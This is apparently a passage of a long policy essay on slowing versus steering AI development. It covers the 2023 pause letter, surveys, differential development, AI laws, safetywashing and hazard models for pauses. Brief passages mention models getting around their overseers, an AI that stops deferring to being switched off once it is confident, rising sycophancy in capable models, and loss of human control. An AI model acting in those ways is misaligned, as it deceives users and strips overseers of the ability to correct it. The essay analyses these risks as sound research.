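The best-known opponents of the letter within AI research were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team. They made their case in a joint online discussion in April 2023. LeCun did not object to regulating products that reach the public, but he argued that regulating research and development would mainly reduce the knowledge people need to make AI better and safer. Ng thought the benefits already visible in education and health care outweighed the realistic risks. He also thought that only governments could stop every team from training larger models, and that it would be terrible policy for them to hold back a technology they did not understand.

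Both men could say this without misreading the letter. Training a larger model is research and development, and the letter's title calls it an experiment. The institute could truthfully say that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and LeCun could still be right that it wanted to regulate research.

LeCun and Russell also agreed about products. Russell told his interviewer that a company that can't make its system follow the rules can't release it, and he compared this to the regulation of aeroplanes and medical software. They disagreed about whether training a model can itself be dangerous. LeCun's line between products and research makes sense for regulation if harm starts when customers get a system, but it leaves out anything that goes wrong earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

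No lab paused because of the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was missing "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed.

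The sentence doesn't mention research, pauses or development. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign it, and it doesn't commit them to any particular measure. Mitigation could mean a testing regime or a worldwide halt. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't make clear which, because governments try to prevent both without abolishing virology or nuclear physics, but they do forbid some work in both fields.

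Few critics claimed that the statement demanded a halt, but some sceptics found it suspicious that several signatories kept funding AI research. That is suspicious only if the statement means that the research should stop. The White House read it more plainly. When asked about the statement, its press secretary said that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks".

| Text | What the signatories asked for | How critics or the press described it | Was that accurate? |
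|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on beneficial AI, January 2015 | More research, on safety as well as benefits | Luddite alarm; a pledge to "rein in" research | No |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | A ban on one class of weapons | A campaign to ban "killer robots" | Yes, but ITIF's claim that it would harm the field is a separate matter |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training models beyond GPT-4 | A pause, halt or ban on AI research | Partly: it covered some research, at a few companies |
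| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk, by unspecified means | Publicity, or hypocrisy by people who kept building AI | It asked for no halt, so continued research did not contradict it |

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, so critics who say it wants a ban are no longer misreading it.

### Warnings as publicity

Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same texts. They think AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them keep building. It makes their products sound powerful and may bring regulation that suits them. When companies shape the rules meant to control them to their own benefit, political scientists call it regulatory capture.

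Kayser-Bril (2026) is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more evidence, while AI companies respond to evidence of present harm by pointing to a much larger harm in the future. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. Then executives including Musk called for a moratorium, which none of them observed. Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

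Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He adds that Musk had used the trick before, by promoting the "hyperloop", a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for a high-speed railway in California.

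This shows that existential risk entered official language in 2023 and that some politicians then favoured light rules, but not why the executives spoke. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement unlikely and supposes that they noticed a useful story and adopted it. Another explanation for the timing is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just appeared and had surprised many people, including politicians.

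His account fits executives better than it fits most of the people who gave the warning. A nonprofit published the extinction statement, which he says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published, and many university professors signed it. Turing and Good had no AI products to sell. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that it had supported the AI Act, the law the warnings supposedly distracted from. Its pause letter also asked for liability for harm caused by AI, outside audits and new regulators. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for liability. But a large company might welcome expensive audits that keep out smaller competitors, so the letter's demands don't rule out that some signatories sought regulatory capture.

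Kayser-Bril remarks that even the nuclear industry never advertised the danger of its own reactors, to show how unusual the AI companies' strategy is. The comparison could equally be a reason to doubt that the warnings are a strategy, since an industry that needs public support usually says its product is safe. ITIF thought in 2016 that the warnings would scare investors and politicians away from AI, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks they protect the industry. Both could be partly right if the warnings help the leading companies but hurt the rest of the field.

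The warnings have not made AI companies popular, if they were meant to. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Employees have an interest too, and some admit it. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, and his departure is hard to explain as marketing for the company. Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who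 profits from saying so, but someone who relies on a company's word for it has good reason to ask who profits.

### Does believing in the risk go with wanting a halt?

Surveys suggest that people who believe in the risk mostly want more caution, and that only a minority choose a halt when offered a milder option.

The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey's answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Depending on how the question was put, between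 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should get more priority.

AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes it in detail. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9%. A much larger share, 72%,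 wanted more or much more safety research.

Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. If the people who answered that question were similar to those who answered the question about pace, then at least a third of the 51% did not want AI to develop more slowly, and at least four in five did not want it to develop much more slowly. These are minimums because they assume that everyone who wanted a slower pace also gave a probability of at least 10%. A halt was not one of the possible answers to the question about pace, so some of the 9% who wanted much slower development may have wanted a halt.

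The sample has obvious weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 edition, and AI Impacts defended its methods in an *FAQ*. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, at least in 2023.

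Asking a different question also gives a very different impression of what researchers worry about. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts findings, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe some decades away and still worry more, day to day, about disinformation.

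More recent surveys of researchers are much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, but just under 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently about the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If it is the same survey, just over a tenth chose stopping, which is about a dozen researchers and too few to support a firm conclusion.

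The public is more worried about AI than researchers are and more willing to support stopping it, but the level of support depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. Three American polls from September 2026 illustrate this.

| Poll | Belief in the risk | Options on pace and what people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Four options, including "stop" until safety can be evaluated (30%) and slow down (47%) |
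| Politico | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Pause more advanced models (48%) or continue (31%) |
| CBS News/YouGov | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Very few would stop AI completely; people prefer to slow it down |

The Politico figures come from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that the poll surveyed 2,064 adults online. Respondents who wanted a slower pace had to choose between a pause and carrying on, which probably pushed some of them towards the pause. The Quinnipiac poll had a separate option for slowing down, which more people chose than stopping. Its "stop" option would also last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, explains why so few people wanted to stop AI completely: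 most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical breakthroughs.

At least 43% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop, which is well over half of those concerned. Regulation was more popular than either stopping or slowing. In the same poll, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

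Worry still makes some difference to support for a pause. In the Politico poll, 72% of voters on the left saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause, compared with 61% and 44% on the right. Politico asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across all six countries, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk and 45% to 51% supported a pause.

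People who have thought about the danger for years are just as divided over the remedy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They suggested different responses, and some explained why certain measures might be worse than the problem. Palisade's interviews show the same spread among people close to the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high, and stays in his job because he believes his work reduces it. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the experimental pause by a single company, puts the chance of extinction at about half.

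## Steering: lowering the risk without aiming to slow AI

Neel Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind makes sense only if safety research can lower the risk while capability research continues. Everyone who favours steering has to believe something like this. The best-known argument for it predates both OpenAI and Anthropic and arose from pessimism about bans.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

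In his 2002 essay, Bostrom wrote that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people can affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

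The order matters because people are exposed to a dangerous technology until a defence against it exists. If the technology arrives in five years and the defence in eight, people are exposed for three years. Bringing the defence forward by three years, or delaying only the technology by three years, would prevent that exposure. Delaying both by three years would still leave people exposed for three years.

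Sandberg gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so Google, the American National Security Agency and others are racing to put new encryption in place first. This doesn't require slowing down quantum computing.

Sandberg also explains why speeding up technologies is politically easier than holding them back. If ten laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same calculation favours protective technologies. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of recognising the value of a good project, there is about a 65% chance that at least one funds it.

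Bostrom's principle was never purely an alternative to slowing down, because it involves delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up defences. Speeding up a defence is steering, but delaying a danger is slowing, even if it affects only one technology. Later versions of the principle lean further towards slowing. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. Its original abstract suggested that it may be good to "delay" technologies that increase risk. A revision in December 2023 changed this to "delay or halt", and the journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept that wording. The revision also described the approach as one lens among several, and not a substitute for broader governance.

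### Sorting an AI agent

Sandbrink's group divides technologies into four categories, which a summary of the paper defines by their effect on the risk. One example of a risk is an AI agent that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made this a practical worry in 2026, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats it as proof that frontier models matter to national security.

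- The agent is a risk-increasing technology, because criminals could use it to break into hospitals or banks.
- A safety technology modifies the agent itself. Training could make it refuse to attack a system without the owner's permission.
- A defensive technology leaves the agent alone and protects its targets, for instance by repairing software before anyone attacks it.
- A substitute gives people much of the same benefit with less risk. A scanner that only checks code its owner submits, and cannot act on a network, might do for most companies.

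Following the principle would then mean funding the last three and, if possible, holding back the agent until the repairs are done. But a tool has to find flaws before it can repair them, and an attacker could use it to find the same flaws. The best defensive technology may well be the dangerous agent itself, given to defenders a few months early, in which case its place in the list depends on who gets it first.

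Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks it is a major problem that people often can't tell whether a technology is defensive or offensive. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that connecting brains to computers is "obviously" defensive, and others have told him that it is "obviously" offensive. He also thinks that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still help, just as the locks on his house are useful even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

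In his 2002 essay, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it in that category. People applying the same principle can therefore favor either racing to superintelligence or delaying it, depending on which catastrophe they fear more.

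Experts can also misjudge a technology completely. Sandberg says the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the 1960s which surfaces would not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep this secret, and American engineers used his book to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg concludes that people can sometimes predict whether a technology will do good, and that this is easiest when its effects are direct and hardest when the technology is general-purpose. AI is about as general as a technology can be. A particular safeguard is much easier to judge, which is a reason to apply the principle to pieces of AI research rather than to AI as a whole.

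### Making safety part of the job

Stuart Russell wants safety to be part of what counts as good AI, rather than a separate technology that has to keep up. He has often pointed out that civil engineers don't talk about "bridges that don't fall down", because not falling down is part of what they mean by a bridge. By the same standard, a powerful AI system that escapes control is bad AI.

Russell's technical proposal is to stop giving machines fixed objectives, because people cannot write down everything they care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out not knowing what those preferences are, learn about them from what people do, and act while still uncertain about them.

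Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to let them switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Let U be the value to a person of an action a robot could take. The robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. A person who knows what they want will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative.

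Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting is worth 7, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad. Waiting is still better than acting at once if the person judges wrongly less than about 46% of the time.

This answers the worry that a capable system would resist correction, but the result depends on the robot staying uncertain about U, because a robot that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if the designers misdescribe the possible human preferences, the robot can become confident of something false and stop deferring. Today's frontier models still learn largely from rewards for what developers can measure, which is the approach Russell wants to replace.

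The bridge comparison is also weak because bridge builders have building codes as well as professional standards, and a collapsed bridge is hard to overlook. A company may not notice a subtle fault in its model for months, and in the meantime it may be ahead of a competitor that stopped to check for one. Redefining good AI won't change that unless customers or governments adopt the definition too.

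### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers who want to make AI safer without restricting science can exempt research or set a threshold so high that only a few companies reach it. The threshold is usually a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, one of the best freely available models of spring 2024, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold that California and New York chose.

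| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Duties before a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of AI in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | None for models made solely for scientific research; others must notify the European Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Security measures, a means of full shutdown and a written safety plan before training starts |
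| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework, and summaries for the state of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, in force from January 2027) | After amendment, much the same companies as SB 53 | A published safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |

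The EU act has the broadest exemption. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and any research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A university laboratory can therefore train and study a model without having to meet any of the act's requirements. For the most part, a company can do the same until it sells the model or puts it into service.

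California and New York rely mainly on their thresholds, so a researcher who studies existing models or trains small ones has no obligations under either law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also excluded universities doing academic research from its definition of a large developer, though no university could have afforded to meet that definition.

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024, was different because its duties began before training. A developer would first have needed to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The developer could not then have released the model, or used it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would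 have checked compliance every year.

Opponents said that the bill would stifle research. Yann LeCun objected that it regulated research and development, and Andrew Ng that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. Both described the bill accurately. Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known researchers in computer vision, worried specifically about academics, who depend on models that companies give away. A company might stop giving models away if it remained responsible for what other people did with them and had to be able to shut them down.

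Hardly any researchers would have had to comply with SB 1047, because few run experiments that cost $100 million. But the harm Li described would reach them through the companies that supply their models. The final amendments reduced this problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control, and the bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers. Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the false sense of security it would give the public, rather than to any harm to science, because a rule for the largest models would miss smaller ones that could be just as dangerous.

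Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and mainly kept disclosure requirements. Amodei writes that Anthropic backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to test models and block their release. LawAI, a think tank, is closer to his earlier position. It argues for "radical optionality", meaning that governments should avoid overregulating for now but quickly build the institutions and legal powers they would need to act later.

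### What happens before release

Rules about releasing models don't cover damage done during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, or models that a company keeps for itself. The EU act's preamble says that its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If the greatest danger comes from AI systems doing AI research inside a company, these duties don't cover it.

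SB 53 partly closes the gap. A large developer's safety framework must address the risks of internal use, including a model getting around its overseers. But the law lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real". He expects less scrupulous companies could easily satisfy a reporting requirement without becoming safer.

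Properly covering training and internal use would mean regulating research, at least at the largest companies. SB 1047 was an attempt to do this. Anyone who wants safeguards at these stages, where the danger arises, therefore cannot also promise to leave all research alone.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Steering by funding also assumes that people can tell safety research from capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability.

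Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They found the single combination of scores along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used each model's position on it as its general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

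| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
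| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could improve its scores in the first four rows by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Training compute predicted these scores about as well as capability did. The last two rows are more useful to someone deciding what to fund. More capable models were more likely to flatter their users, so waiting for better models would have made this problem worse.

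Even the choice of formula can affect the measured overlap with capability. Two common ways of scoring how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right gave correlations of 20.1% and 95.5% with accuracy on the same test. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure this overlap rather than trust intuition about which work counts as safety.

The study compares models with one another, so it shows that capability raises many safety scores, but not that safety research raises capability. There is other evidence for that. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train models to follow instructions, a method that grew partly out of alignment research. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method in ChatGPT, which did more than any other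 product to start the commercial race. Ren and colleagues add that "scalable oversight", research on how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves, increasingly means making models better at mathematics.

Their models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures could be quite different for current models. But safety and capability research still overlap, so the practical difficulty probably remains. The overlap also helps, because companies will adopt safety methods that improve their products even if no law requires it. Methods that only make a model safer need outside funding, and probably regulation as well.

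### Competition and the race to the top

One willing funder is enough to produce a safety method, but the method protects people only if the companies building dangerous systems use it. Nielsen points out that making one AI system respect human values does nothing about the systems other people build. Sandberg gives the example of locks that the United States developed in the 1960s to prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

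In a race, a company has a further reason to skip such measures. If one of two equal competitors moves a fifth of its capability researchers to safety, it has only four-fifths as many as its rival doing the work that wins customers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* uses evolutionary game theory to model races of this kind. It finds that punishing unsafe developers by slowing them down generally reduces unsafe behaviour, even when the punishment is not very efficient. When the risk of disaster is low, however, very efficient punishment can hold back harmless innovation. The punishment in this model works by slowing some developers down, so it goes beyond steering.

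Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable, and recruits, customers and the media then press other companies to copy it. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

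This is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Zvi praises both commitments but reports that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that recruits' praise is good evidence of what attracted them. A candidate who wants to work at Anthropic has good reason to praise its safety practices, whether or not they were why the candidate chose the company.

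Amodei says that a leading company can pull others along with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi objects that Anthropic's lead causes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the gain in safety isn't worth the faster race if even the best company's safety is woefully inadequate. He would also accept less influence in return for less speed, since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, though less powerfully. The case for staying in front depends on how much less powerfully, which is an empirical question. Amodei has seen while recruiting that rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices, but this doesn't show how much faster they build because Anthropic is ahead.

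## When extra time lowers the risk

Delaying a dangerous AI model lowers the risk if people learn how to make it safer in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when people first proposed a pause, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Waiting can also be dangerous, because existing models may do harm while researchers work on better safeguards. A fairly simple formula compares the two effects.

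### State hazard and step hazard

The formula uses hazard, which here means the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of a catastrophe within that year is about 11%, and a cumulative hazard of 1 means a 63% risk.

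In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the danger into two kinds. State hazard builds up with the time people spend at a given level of capability, since a model in use for longer has more chances to do harm. Step hazard comes from moving to a higher level, where nobody yet knows how the new model will behave, and it depends on how far developers go, not how fast. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan explains a model of AI regulation by comparing the two hazards to the dangers of a mountain, where every day high up carries some risk and so does every stretch of the climb.

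Suppose developers take 18 months to get from today's models to much stronger ones. Having the models around adds a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps to stronger models add a step hazard of 0.5 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68, which means a 49% risk. If the developers take 36 months and change nothing else, the state hazard doubles and the step hazard stays the same. The cumulative hazard is then 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, and the risk rises to 58%.

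People usually slow down in order to be careful. The benefit then comes from the care, such as extra testing, which the formula counts as safety research. But the assumption that speed itself makes no difference could be wrong. If hurried staff skip checks, slowing down would also lower the step hazard.

Before dangerous AI exists, the state hazard of waiting comes from everything else that might end civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of his book, Bostrom judged this hazard low compared with the step hazard of AI. That favours taking time before the dangerous steps, provided people use it well.

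### When a month's pause pays

Imagine that a company stops capability research for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. During that month the step hazard is zero, but the company's existing models remain in use, with a hazard of w. Meanwhile its safety researchers learn something that removes a share m of all later hazard. If the hazard still ahead is A, the month saves m × A and costs w. The pause lowers the risk when

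m × A > w.

Binder (2021) worked with an earlier version of this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and Gan gives the exact result for longer pauses. A pause of d months shrinks the hazard ahead from A to A × e^(−md). The wait itself adds w × (1 − e^(−md)) / m, which is slightly less than w × d because the new knowledge also makes the existing models safer.

Suppose the remaining hazard is 1.0, which means a 63% risk without a pause, and the current hazard is 0.01 a month. If safety research removes 5% of later hazard each month, the first month of a pause removes 0.05 and adds 0.01, so it is well worth taking. After 12 months, the hazard ahead has fallen to 0.55 and the wait has added 0.09, for a total of 0.64 and a risk of about 47%. If safety research removes no hazard, the hazard ahead stays at 1.0, the same wait adds 0.12, and the risk rises to about 67%.

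| Share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes | Risk after a 12-month pause (63% without one) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 59% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 31% |

In this example, safety research only has to remove more than 1% of the hazard a month for the pause to lower the risk, because the existing models are not very dangerous yet and most of the danger lies ahead. Late in the process, the same pause can be a bad mistake. Suppose the company is almost finished, with only 0.1 of hazard ahead, and its current model adds 0.05 a month. Carrying on means a risk of about 10%. Pausing for a year raises that to about 40%, even if safety research still removes 5% of the hazard a month, because the company spends the year exposed to a dangerous model to avoid a small remaining danger.

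That second result assumes that the company keeps its dangerous model running during the pause, though a real company could switch it off. It also assumes that the danger ends once the last step is complete, perhaps because a very capable AI that people still control helps them control its successors. If the danger continues after that, the hazard ahead is larger than 0.1, and a late pause could still be worthwhile.

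### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan, of Texas A&M University, used these ideas to ask whether a regulator could cap the monthly hazard while also ensuring that no level of capability arrives more than a year later than it would have at full speed. A year is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up.

The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its AI models speed up capability research, and its stock of compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

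At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control. Capability grows slowly for a year and then very fast, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, which is roughly 5% a month for all companies together. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so this would take at least 17 months.

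The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. Safety research can therefore be somewhat less productive than Gan assumes, but if its productivity is below 57% of the assumed value, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule, because it could not learn enough in that time even if it did only safety research.

Because the company is also trying to build stronger models, Gan proposes a plan called "learn-then-replay". The company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. This works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for the 30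 months, so they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

Nobody has measured the inputs behind these percentages. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also writes about pacing, and calls them "judgments, not estimates". The group judged that full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk, and that a system of safety assessments and limits on risk would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan represented that system as a year's pause and calculated that, for the risk to fall that far, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

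The model assumes that a year of safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, then calculates what more time and compute would achieve. It therefore doesn't show that safety research works. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and who reports having checked everything.

Some of the conclusions don't depend much on how dangerous AI is. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and found the same minimum levels of productivity, because the ceiling in each version fell in proportion to the danger. Other assumptions matter more. If half of what researchers learn from early models is useless for the strongest ones, learn-then-replay requires more productive safety research than Gan assumes. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers lose 43%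 of five-year services under the plan.

In Gan's model, slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. For example, a rule that leaves only 7.7% of compute for capability research stretches the 18 months to 30 and, in that case, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying alignment with them felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models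 reach critical levels of capability and used it for alignment.

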